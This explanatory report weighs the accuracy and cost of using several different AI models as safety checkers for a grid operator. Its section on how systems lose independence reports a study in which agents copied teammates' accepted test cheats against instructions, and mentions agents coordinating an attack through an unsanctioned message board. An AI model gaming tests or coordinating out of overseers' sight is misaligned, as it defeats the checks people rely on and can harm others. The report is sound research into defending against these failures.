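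With only 17 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%. Grading may affect the figure even more. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, ran Qwen3-235B, a version of which was in Chen's pool, twelve times on each of the same test's 500 problems. The model answered all but seven (98.6%) correctly at least once. It can therefore solve at least ten of Chen's 17 problems, given more attempts or a grader that accepts more ways of writing the answer. The all-wrong rate on these problems is probably lower now, because laboratories have released stronger models since June and adding a system to a pool can never raise the rate.

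The form of the questions also made a large difference to how often every model was wrong. When Chen tested 52 models on 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model answered each question correctly. Chen then removed the options and had 18 models write their own answers, and all 18 were wrong on 10 of 79 questions, or 12.7%. Multiple-choice options make it likely that some model will guess correctly. If 18 models picked at random among four options, at least one would be right 99.4% of the time. Five AI judges graded the written answers by majority vote. The all-wrong rate would fall to 3.8% if one judge's approval were enough and rise to 24.1% if all five had to approve.

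A checker that must answer "safe" or "unsafe" will often be right by chance. During testing, the operator should ask it for reasons, and count a correct verdict as a success only if the reason is also correct.

### Why routers gain so little

On the mathematics problems, the best single model scored 83.6% and a perfect selector would have scored 94.8%. A real router has to choose a model without knowing the correct answers. Chen tried four routers on a smaller pool of 15 models and a mix of easier tests, where the best model scored 92.3% and perfect selection would have reached 96.7%. The best router closed 9% of that gap, too little to distinguish from zero. Two did worse than always using the best model. In the fourth, GPT-5-mini read a summary of every model's strengths and picked the best overall model for every question.

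Larger studies have had similar results. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five collections of questions. The best was between 10.6 and 29.4 percentage points below perfect selection, and the top five methods differed by only 0.22 points on average. One of the five simply looks up similar past questions and copies the choice that worked for them. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) found that the best router for eight small models recovered 7.5% to 14.4% of the possible gain. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) reports that several widely used commercial routers failed to reliably beat a simple baseline.

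Lu and colleagues trace the problem to routers learning which models are good in general. Much of the possible gain lies in the few questions that most models get wrong, and a model's average score is a poor guide to whether it will get those right. Training eight routers on about 300,000 questions, with larger networks to read the questions, added only 1.24 points on average.

Part of an apparent gain can also be luck. Suppose two systems have the same abilities, and each has an independent 80% chance of answering any question correctly. A perfect selector would still score 1 − 0.2² = 96%. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, compared five versions of one model that differed only in their random seeds, and found that chance could explain 0.096 of an apparent gap of 0.113. Lu and colleagues tested a more varied pool, and about 93% of the gap remained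 when they asked each model ten times. The models' strengths there were therefore mostly real, but the routers couldn't predict them from the question.

Routing works better when the case itself shows which system specialises in it. Cakiroglu and colleagues recovered about half of the gap in a control experiment with predictable specialities. The grid operator could likewise send questions about Korean grid rules to a Korean model, if tests show that it answers them better. Routing can improve average accuracy, but it sends each case to only one system, so there is no backup to catch that system's mistakes.

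### When the others outvote the best member

A majority vote of three systems is more accurate than the best of them only if it corrects more of that system's mistakes than it adds. When the verdicts are "safe" or "unsafe", the vote corrects a mistake by the best system if both of the others are right, and adds one if the best system is right and both of the others are wrong. The operator can count both kinds of case in its test records.

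Suppose the best checker is wrong on 4% of plans, and two weaker ones make mistakes unrelated to its own.

| Error rate of each weaker checker | Vote wrong if the weaker two err independently | Vote wrong if they share every mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.5% | 4% |
| 10% | 1.7% | 10% |
| 17% | 4.0% | 17% |
| 20% | 5.3% | 20% |

Adding two weaker checkers with error rates of up to about 17% can improve the result, but only if they also differ from each other. If the same teacher model trained both, their shared answer wins every vote, and the best checker has no effect.

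Real pools often contain models of very unequal accuracy. Chen simulated votes for all 455 possible trios of the 15 models, and on average the vote scored 10 points below the trio's best member on a hard test and 2 points below it on easier ones. But when the models had similar accuracy, three different models beat three separate answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 points on the hard test.

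One remedy is to weight the votes. If checkers make errors independently and each is as reliable on safe plans as on unsafe ones, a checker's verdict multiplies the odds that the verdict is correct by (1 − error rate) ÷ error rate. That factor is 24 for a checker with a 4% error rate and 4 for one with a 20% error rate. Two of the weaker checkers together give a factor of only 4 × 4 = 16, so the operator should side with the stronger checker when both disagree with it. Three give a factor of 64 and should outweigh it. Checkers that share mistakes should get less weight than this formula gives them.

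A weak checker's objections can trigger a human review even if the checker doesn't get an equal vote. Suppose two strong checkers both pass the same 10 dangerous plans in 1,000, and a weak one catches 6 of those but also objects to 100 safe plans that the others pass. Under majority rule, the strong checkers would outvote it every time. If each objection instead sends the plan to an engineer, the operator catches 6 more dangerous plans for 106 reviews, or about 18 reviews per catch. That is worthwhile if a review takes ten minutes and a missed plan can kill someone.

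### Choosing candidates by how they write

Writing test plans with reliable answers is slow, so an operator with dozens of candidates needs a way to narrow the field. Ross Tieman and Evan Markou looked for clues in the models' ordinary writing. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, they collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They then measured how much two models' answers have in common with a file compressor, a program that shortens text by exploiting its patterns. If C(x) is the compressed length of answer x, and C(xy) that of both answers joined together, the distance is

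(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) ÷ the larger of C(x) and C(y).

Suppose two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately. If they compress to 550 bytes together, the distance between them is (550 − 400) ÷ 500 = 0.3. If they compress to 800 bytes together, the distance is 0.8, because they share few patterns that the compressor can use to shorten them.

This distance also depends on the length of the answers and how often they use each character. To remove these effects, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of every answer, measured the distances again and subtracted the distances predicted from the shuffled versions. The remainder reflects how models order their text. On ten tests with answer keys, pairs that were further apart on this measure gave the same wrong answer less often, after adjustments for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The correlation was negative on all ten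 tests but averaged only −0.22. The measure can therefore help draw up a shortlist, but it can't establish that a particular pair will fail differently.

Tieman and Markou then scored all 501,942 possible sets of five models by estimating how many truly different members each set contains, from 1 to 5. They compared the 200 highest-scoring sets with other sets of about equal accuracy. They used half of each test's questions to match the sets and the other half to compare them. By majority vote, the high-scoring sets gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions and the others gave 12.7. The high-scoring sets also gave slightly more right answers, 72.4 against 71.6.

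The chosen sets gave fewer wrong answers on all ten tests, although about a third of the total reduction came from one very difficult test. In a related comparison, the number of questions on which all five members were wrong fell by only about 0.4 per 100, so choosing sets this way did little to raise the limit on accuracy. It helped mainly because wrong members agreed with each other less often and so formed fewer wrong majorities.

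Tieman and Markou identified the best member of each chosen set from the questions they didn't use for scoring. That member was right on 84.7 questions per 100, compared with 72.4 for the vote. The vote gave fewer wrong answers than the best member but left 16 questions unanswered.

### Abstaining when the systems disagree

An operator can require more agreement before accepting an answer. The table shows the results for 100 questions under four rules, using the sets of systems that Tieman and Markou chose.

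| Rule for five systems | Right | Wrong | Not answered | Share of given answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer wins | 78.1 | 14.6 | 7.3 | 16% |
| At least three agree | 72.4 | 11.4 | 16.1 | 14% |
| At least four agree | 50.7 | 5.0 | 44.3 | 9% |
| All five agree | 28.0 | 1.4 | 70.6 | 5% |

Requiring unanimity removes nine tenths of the wrong answers but leaves most cases without an answer. Whether that is acceptable depends on who or what handles the remaining cases. These sets included some weak models, and Liu got much better coverage from four strong ones. All four gave the same answer on 85% of the MATH-500 problems, and 99.5% of those answers were right.

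Liu's finding that unanimous answers to science questions were right only 76.9% of the time may be unreliable. On another multiple-choice test, Liu's four-member panel scored 46%, whereas Chen measured 85% for one of those members, Claude Sonnet 4.6. A gap that large suggests a problem with how Liu ran or graded the multiple-choice tests.

If several systems all give the wrong verdict on whether a plan is "safe" or "unsafe", they necessarily agree, so requiring unanimity doesn't catch the error. Suppose this happens to three checkers on 1% of plans. Suppose also that each checker has to state where every repair crew will be at each step, and that a checker that gets this wrong gives the most common wrong answer half the time. All three then give that answer on only 0.5³ × 1% = 0.125% of plans. On most of the other plans where all three are wrong, their statements differ, which alerts the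 operator. Asking for details that engineers can compare may therefore add more protection than a fourth checker.

For the same reason, a checker should work out its own answer before it sees any others. When Liu had Qwen3-235B rate its own twelve attempts at each problem, its top-rated answers were right 93.2% of the time, compared with 95.2% for its most common answers. Using the four models' separate answers to choose among the same attempts raised accuracy to 96.6%. A method that takes less computation is to measure how low a probability a second model assigns to the first model's answer. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), this measure was, on average over 15 pairs of models, a better guide to when to abstain than the first model's own uncertainty.

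### How systems lose their independence at work

Checkers that made different mistakes in testing can start making the same ones in use if they see one another's work. Reid and colleagues call this conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents to measure how strong such influence can be.

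The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so correct code would fail it. They could cheat by writing code that produced whatever the faulty test expected. Their instructions forbade this and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. In most experiments, agents could open a shared file of their teammates' submissions. The results below come from several of the experiments.

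| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

If one of three agents cheats and the others see that the cheat was accepted, both will copy it roughly 0.94² = 88% of the time. Two agents working alone would both cheat about 0.07² = 0.5% of the time. Testing each agent by itself would not reveal this copying.

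Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents worked well only if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one marked as accepted.

The habit carried over to new problems within the same conversation. Even though the new problem's shared file was empty, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen none. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting a new session for each task therefore removes most of the effect.

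Vaid ran most of the experiments with copies of one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and all the tasks involved programming. Honest mistakes about switching plans might spread less easily than a trick that gets work accepted. The results also varied by model. An accepted cheat raised GPT-5.6 Terra's cheating rate from 17% to 58%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites another study in which an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a model's developer is a poor guide to how often it will copy cheats.

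Agents may also find ways to communicate that nobody planned. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Setting up three checkers for the grid

The operator can now choose its checkers and write the rules for using them:

1. **Choose the set by replaying the tests.** Ten candidates form only 120 possible trios, so the operator can apply its intended rule to the recorded verdicts of every trio. It should choose on half of the test plans and measure the result on the other half, because the winner of 120 will have been partly lucky. The best single checker belongs in the comparison too. For much larger pools, Shihab and colleagues prove that an operator can start with one system and keep adding whichever corrects the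 most remaining mistakes. The additions will cover at least 63% of the mistakes that the best possible additions could.
2. **Fix what each result means.** If all three checkers say "safe" and their statements about the crews match, the plan goes ahead. If one objects or the statements differ, an engineer looks up the disputed fact. If two or more object, the plan goes back for redrafting. A checker that doesn't answer in time counts as an objection.
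3. **Keep the checkers apart.** Each plan gets a new session with no memory of earlier ones. No checker can read another's verdict, the engineers' decisions or any file where another checker can write. To test the separation, the operator can plant a false "safe, accepted" verdict in every place a checker might reach, and see whether any verdict changes.
4. **Retest after every update.** A change to a checker's instructions or tools counts as an update as well. The operator should update one checker at a time and keep the old version running until the new set has passed, on fresh plans as well as old ones. If an update makes one checker much better than the others, the operator should recalculate whether two of them should still be able to overrule it.

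## What diversity costs in capability and money

Every extra checker adds to the operator's costs. Someone has to train it, the operator has to pay each time it checks a plan, and engineers have to connect it, retest it after updates and keep it secure. Training three models on separate, equally large datasets also takes three times as much data as training one. Diversity can reduce accuracy too. A second supplier's model may be worse than the best one, and a developer who trains three models on the budget for one gets three weaker models. Training objectives that reward disagreement can lower accuracy further.

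### One budget, three models

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a language model's loss from its size and the amount of text it learns from. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Its unit is the nat. The best-known law dates from 2022 and takes its name from DeepMind's Chinchilla model. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the published constants fitted the underlying data badly, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. They recovered 240 training runs from the position and colour of dots in a chart, and in May 2024 they gave corrected constants:

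L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term is loss that no model can avoid. The second falls as the model grows, and the third falls as it gets more text.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. Suppose a developer can afford to train a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, following the corrected law's recommended ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. All three rows below use the same total training compute.

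| | Parameters each | Tokens each | Loss of each model | Computing to run the set on one case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, whole budget | 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.131 | 1 |
| Three models, a third of the budget each | 5.8 billion | 115 billion | 2.199 | 1.7 |
| Three models, a third of the data each | 10 billion | 67 billion | 2.207 | 3 |

Each of the smaller models gives the right next token a probability about 6.6% lower than the single model does, and each model trained on a third of the data gives it a probability about 7.3% lower. Separating the data completely therefore lowers the probability only slightly more. The models in the middle row need 346 billion tokens in total, so if only 200 billion exist, their training sets have to overlap. The main drawback of the set in the last row is that it costs 1.7 times as much to run as the set above it.

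The gaps shrink with scale. For a budget that would train one model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, they are 0.034 and 0.037 nats instead of 0.068 and 0.076. The third decimals are useful only for comparing rows. The first constant alone has a standard error of 0.03, but it cancels out when rows are compared.

This law doesn't predict how many switching plans a model will judge correctly. It covers only the first stage of training, not fine-tuning. Developers have also moved far from the ratio of data to parameters it recommends. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, recent open-weight models had by 2025 trained on 20 times more data per parameter. A newer formula, from *Skaling* (2026), fits better in most of that paper's tests. On one collection of training runs, its errors were about a third as large as the Chinchilla formula's for models larger than those used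 to fit it.

The table also gives the loss of each model alone, and averaging three models' predictions recovers some of it. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) splits the avoidable loss into a part that averaging removes, because the models disagree, and a part that remains. In pairs of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 models, making the models ten times larger cut the first part by about 24% and the second by about 47%. As models grow, disagreement therefore accounts for a larger share of the avoidable loss, and sets of models become more competitive with a single larger one. However, most sets still did worse than a single model at equal total size or computing.

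That growing share seems to conflict with Goel and colleagues' finding that wrong answers become more alike as models improve. Both results may hold, because the first team measured next-token probabilities, while Goel and colleagues measured which options models choose on a test.

A developer can save money by training one model part of the way, then training several copies of it separately, each with the data in a different order. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that the later the copies branch off, the less they disagree.

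### When text runs out before computing power

The calculation so far assumes that more training text is always available. A developer with little text has to train on it repeatedly, which makes large models overfit. Under these conditions, several models can beat one larger model.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied how low the loss could go with only 200 million tokens of web text but unlimited computing. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With ordinary settings, the largest did worse than one less than half its size. When they raised the penalty on large parameters to as much as 30 times the usual strength, loss fell steadily with size. They also trained up to eight models that differed only in random starting values and data order, and averaged their outputs. From the resulting curves, they estimated where the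 loss would level off for each approach.

| Approach | Estimated lowest loss |
|---|---|
| One model, ordinary settings | 3.75 |
| One ever larger model, stronger penalty | 3.43 |
| Ever more models of 300 million parameters | 3.34 |
| Ever more models, each ever larger | 3.17 |

With ordinary settings, a developer would need about five times as much text to reach a loss of 3.17. The limits are extrapolations, but three models of 300 million parameters already did better than the 3.43 predicted for a single model of unlimited size. The members can't be too small, however, because sets of 150-million-parameter models levelled off above 3.43.

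Later tests, which used only 100 million tokens, support the same conclusion. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), sets of four models had a loss 0.12 to 0.20 nats lower than the corresponding wider or deeper single models. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier recipe for single models reached its best loss, 3.35, at about 10¹⁹ operations and got worse with more. Their own recipe reached 3.27 with the same amount of computation and went below 3.20 with ten times as much. Their recipe used both several models and better training settings, so the improvement can't all be attributed to using several models.

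These corpora are tiny compared with the 15 trillion tokens used to train Apertus, and nobody has shown that the advantage persists at that scale. But a utility's own archive is small too. Kim, Kotha and colleagues tested a similar situation by continuing to train a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens of mathematics. One model averaged 35.8% on three tests, while four models together averaged 40.4% and eight averaged 40.6%. A single model trained in the ordinary way on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%.

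A utility could likewise fine-tune four copies of a base model on its archive and probably gain accuracy. It would gain much less redundancy, because all four would start from the same base model and train on the same archive. These studies measured average loss and test scores, not how often all the models in a set fail on the same case.

Running eight models on every case is expensive, so an operator may want to distil them into one. The Stanford team did this by having the eight models write text, then training a new 300-million-parameter model on that text and the original training text. The new model reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the eight models together and 3.57 for the best ordinary model of its size. It kept 83% of the eight models' gain over the ordinary model at an eighth of the running cost. But an operator that uses only the distilled model has no second verdict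 to compare and no backup if the model fails. It should at least keep the original models and run them on a sample of plans.

### How far behind the second choice is

Most operators will buy their models, so for them the loss of capability is the distance between the best model and the next ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured it in days. The method takes an open-weight model's score on an index from the company Artificial Analysis and looks up when a publicly available closed model first scored as high. On 3 December 2026 the figures were:

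| Model | Score | Days behind |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model | 368 | 0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | 337 | 93 |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model | 323 | 177 |

An operator that was satisfied with the best available model in early September therefore gives up little by using Kimi now. The lag was only 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it will keep growing until the next open release. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

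How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the task. Epoch AI put the general lag at four months on average for the early part of 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) reached its figure by comparing the Chinese model GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, had found a lag of 4 to 7 months for slightly older open models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The two used different tests, so these figures don't show that the gap has widened again. The cybersecurity lag matters to a grid operator if a checker also has to notice that someone has tampered with a plan.

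A second closed model may be almost as capable as the first. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported another Artificial Analysis index on which five models from four companies scored between 53 and 58 in October. None of these lags can be converted into an error rate on switching plans.

### What training and use cost now

Suppliers charge by the token, with one price for what the model reads and a higher one for what it writes, including its reasoning. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists the same prices for OpenAI's best public model. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 and $10, according to Willison.

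The total cost depends as much on how long a model works as on these rates. TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* cites an average of $26.54 per task in an Artificial Analysis index. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* reports half price for work submitted in batches, which would suit retesting but not an urgent plan. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that prices for a given level of performance are falling faster than for any earlier transformative technology.

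The computing needed to train a small model is cheap. The 10-billion-parameter model in the scaling-law example takes 1.2 × 10²² operations. Assuming a rented chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $3 an hour, training takes 8,300 chip-hours and costs about $25,000. Computing for a model strong enough to compete costs far more. Kan and colleagues estimate about $15 million for Motif.

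Upkeep doesn't get cheaper in the same way. TrustList notes that Anthropic promises to keep Fable 5.2 available only until 9 November 2027, so a buyer may have to test a replacement within a year. The release of GPT-6.2 changed how OpenAI's interface handles stored reasoning, and came with a guide to the necessary changes. An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own computers avoids changes imposed by a vendor, but has to secure those computers itself and do so quickly. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

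### Three options for the grid operator

Suppose the operator checks 20,000 plans a year. For each one, a checker reads 50,000 tokens of plans and records and writes 10,000. That costs 0.05 × $8 + 0.01 × $40 = $0.80 with Fable or Astra, and $0.20 with Kimi. The remaining assumptions are invented:

- Keeping up one supplier's model, including contracts, security and retesting, takes $100,000 of staff time a year.
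- When the checkers split, an engineer reviews the plan for $50 and always decides correctly.
- A specially built model costs $30 million, half for computing and half for data and staff, and lasts three years. Its servers cost $100,000 a year. The operator runs it beside one bought model, since by itself it would have no backup.
- Every bought model is wrong on 4% of plans. Copies always fail together, while the three suppliers' models fail together on 1%, as in the example with the outdated manual. The special model is weaker and wrong on 10%, but its errors are independent.

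| Per year | Three copies of Fable | Fable, Astra and Kimi | Fable and a special model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use and servers | $48,000 | $36,000 | $116,000 |
| Upkeep | $100,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| Reviews of split verdicts | $0 | $87,000 | $132,000 |
| Building the model | $0 | $0 | $10,000,000 |
| Total | $148,000 | $423,000 | $10.4 million |
| Wrong verdicts that nobody notices | 800 | 200 | 80 |

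Models from three suppliers cost less to use than three copies of the best one, because Kimi is cheap. The operator still pays $275,000 more overall, nearly all of it for engineers, and avoids about 600 unnoticed mistakes, at roughly $460 each. If every check took as much work as an average index task, model use would be the main cost instead, and three copies of Fable would cost about $1.6 million a year to run.

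The special model removes another 120 mistakes at about $84,000 each. That is far too much to spend on preventing a false alarm, but it may be reasonable for preventing a mistake that could kill a repair crew. Thirty utilities could split the cost of building the model for about $330,000 a year each, but they would all be subject to the same model's mistakes.

Independent errors are also the best case. If the special model and Fable failed together on 1% of plans, the operator would spend $10 million a year and do no better than with three ordinary suppliers. The operator can't measure how often they fail together before the model exists, but it can first train a small pilot model on the same unusual data. If the pilot catches none of Fable's mistakes on the test plans, the operator should find out whether the cause is the data or the pilot's size before it commits the other $30 million.

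## Who would pay for diversity

An operator that buys checkers from three suppliers can compare the extra cost with the mistakes it avoids. But some of the benefit goes to others, and nobody pays the operator for that part.

Suppose ten grid operators in a region all use the best model. Switching to an unrelated, slightly worse model would cost one of them 1 unit a year. It would save the group 5, because a fault in the best model would no longer disable every control room at once, and the operator whose control room still worked could send power to the others. If the ten share the saving equally, the operator that switches spends 1 and gets back only 0.5, so none of them switches on its own. The other nine would gain 4.5 between them and could afford to pay one operator to switch, but each of them is better off if the others pay.

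### Which benefits a supplier can sell

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it doesn't leave less for others and nobody can stop others from using it. A sea wall is an example because it protects every house behind it, including those whose owners paid nothing.

A lower risk of a regional blackout fits this definition, and so does a published list of cases that every model gets wrong. A second opinion on an operator's own plans doesn't, because the supplier can refuse it to anyone who hasn't paid. A spare model falls in between. Its supplier can charge for using it, but everyone who might need it benefits from its existence. Most of them pay nothing until the first model fails, and by then the supplier may have gone out of business.

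### A better ranking that leaves both firms worse off

Shared advice can do harm even when no system fails. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) considers two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter or an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest remaining candidate on its list.

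The result depends on two conditions:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice in either ranking is on average better than the second choice.
- The firm that hires second does better on average if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking, because good candidates are more likely to be left.

If both hold, then for recruiters of any accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm would choose whatever its rival does, although both would hire better people if both kept their recruiters. The proof runs roughly as follows:

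1. Start with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the recruiters. A firm whose rival uses it does better with its own recruiter. If it hires second, the shared list offers only a second choice, while the recruiter may offer a fresh first choice.
2. Raise the algorithm's accuracy until that firm no longer cares which it uses. Two firms with the algorithm now do exactly as well as a firm that keeps its recruiter against a rival with the algorithm.
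3. By the second condition, the firm with the recruiter would do better still if its rival had a recruiter too. So two recruiters beat two algorithms.
4. Raise the accuracy slightly more. Each firm now strictly prefers the algorithm, and both are still worse off than with recruiters.

Suppose, for example, that three candidates are worth 200, 100 and 0 to either firm. Each pair of candidates that a ranking puts in the wrong order multiplies a recruiter's chance of producing that ranking by 0.5, and the algorithm's chance by 0.46. Recruiters then put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire.

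| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 124.2 | 122.9 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 127.7 | 123.6 |

The algorithm gives the better result in both columns, so both firms adopt it and end up with 123.6 instead of 124.2.

That loss is only half a percent. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples it is about 4%, and in another, with three firms, about 0.2%. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the recruiters, sharing it is better for everyone. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, prove that if every ranking is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one, firms choosing freely achieve at least half of the best possible total, however many firms and rankings there are. If a ranking can violate that condition by any amount, for example through a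 strong bias against some candidates, the loss has no limit.

The hiring result also depends on firms competing for the same people. Two grid operators that check different plans don't compete in this way, so sharing a model is risky for them because both could fail together.

### People whom every system fails

A second product doesn't help some people, because it fails them too. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) examined commercial systems that recognise spoken commands, facial expressions or the mood of a text, comparing three competing systems on each of eleven datasets. On a set of spoken digits, the three systems got 22%, 26% and 47% of recordings wrong. All three failed on the same 12.9% of recordings, compared with the 2.7% expected if their errors had been independent. On most datasets,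 all three systems failed on roughly half of the inputs that the best system got wrong.

Toups and colleagues deliberately made no correction for difficulty, but they had no trouble labelling the facial expressions that defeated all three systems.

Their results over time are better evidence of who will pay. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's system got 303 more reviews right in a set of Chinese reviews, each of which at least one rival already got right. Across all the improvements in the data, only 10% of newly correct answers were on cases that both rivals got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of the mistakes available to fix.

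A supplier that fixed the cases that all the current systems get wrong should profit, because it could serve customers nobody else could. But a supplier can't see its rivals' mistakes. The philosopher Kathleen Creel says in Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) that suppliers may not know that their systems all fail the same people. A government or foundation could pay for joint tests and publish the results, which would cost far less than training a model.

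### Where the market supplies variety by itself

A shared algorithm doesn't make everyone worse off. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) extends the two-firm hiring model to many firms, with applicants who prefer some firms to others. If firms judge applicants separately, an applicant needs to impress only one firm to get a job. With many firms, nearly all the jobs go to the best applicants if extreme misjudgments are rare. Firms therefore lose more by sharing an algorithm than in the two-firm model.

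Applicants gain on average, however, because anyone who passes the shared algorithm passes it at every firm and can choose their favourite employer. The number of jobs is fixed, so sharing an algorithm changes who is left without a job but not how many people are. A strong applicant whom the algorithm underrates gets no second chance. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) adds that inequality can grow if firms' rankings agree more about one group than about another.

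This reply weakens the case for subsidising diversity in hiring, where an applicant hired on a second chance takes a job from someone else. It doesn't apply to speech recognition or to switching plans. A checker that catches one more dangerous plan doesn't cause another checker to miss one.

Competition can also reward being different. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, gives the example of two producers who use the same AI tool to make one of two kinds of content, worth 3 and 2. If both make the same kind, they split its value. If one producer makes the first kind with probability p, the other earns an average of 3 − 1.5p from making the first kind and 1 + p from making the second. These are equal at p = 0.8, so each producer makes the less valuable kind a fifth of the time. The public would get the most if each made it two fifths of the time. Total value averages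 3.0 if both always make the first kind, 3.6 under competition and 3.8 at the two-fifths rate.

Raghavan then had six small language models play a word game in which players who give the same answer share the point. Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time when playing alone, and Phi-3.5 only 68%. With enough players, those using Phi-3.5 scored higher, because its valid answers were more varied. A developer with a weaker but unusual model can therefore keep some customers, but only where customers pay for novelty. If a plan is dangerous, every checker should flag it, and no one earns more by giving a rarer answer.

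Research is a more promising source of money. Singer and Garzino Demo point to stomach ulcers, which most doctors attributed to excess acid after an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few researchers kept pursuing the bacterial explanation and turned out to be right. A drug company that used varied AI models to find such an answer could patent the resulting treatment and so recover much of the cost of the variety. Singer and Garzino Demo also expect teams of AI systems to avoid the friction that makes varied human teams expensive. Their evidence comes from human science and mathematical models, so the size of the profit is unknown. Still, if drug companies pay for models that get stuck in different places, utilities may be able to use some of them as checkers.

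### Buyers, insurers, governments and foundations

Developers will pay for a separate model if they expect it to sell, or if their own product needs a backup. Airbus, for example, needed a backup in its flight controls, so it used different software and processors. If neither motive is strong enough, someone else has to pay for the separate model.

**Buyers** can write diversity into their procurement rules. NASA paid Boeing and SpaceX to build crew capsules of different designs. When Boeing's capsule had thruster trouble on its first crewed flight in 2024, its two astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule. In the early 1980s, IBM also required a second supplier for the processor in its personal computer, but Intel licensed its own design to AMD. The second supplier therefore protected IBM against a fire at Intel's factory, but not against a fault in the chip's design. The ten grid operators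 could buy as a group, have some members use another model and split the cost.

**Insurers** can pass part of the shared benefit of diversity on to operators through lower premiums, as fire insurers do for buildings with sprinklers. Suppose an insurer covers 100 operators, and each has a 1% chance per year of causing $10 million in damage. Expected claims are $10 million a year whichever models the operators use. If the failures are independent, $40 million covers the claims in 99.7% of years. If all 100 operators fail together, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion about once a century. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital for all but the worst year in 200, so an insurer whose operators all fail together would need the full $1 billion.

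Each operator that moves to an unrelated model then frees about $10 million of capital. If capital costs 6% a year, that is worth $600,000 annually. A discount of half that, $300,000, would cover the extra $275,000 that the operator in the earlier cost example paid for three suppliers. But the discount reflects only insured losses, not those of households that lose power. An insurer can also refuse to cover the risk. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its cyber policies to exclude catastrophic state-backed attacks.

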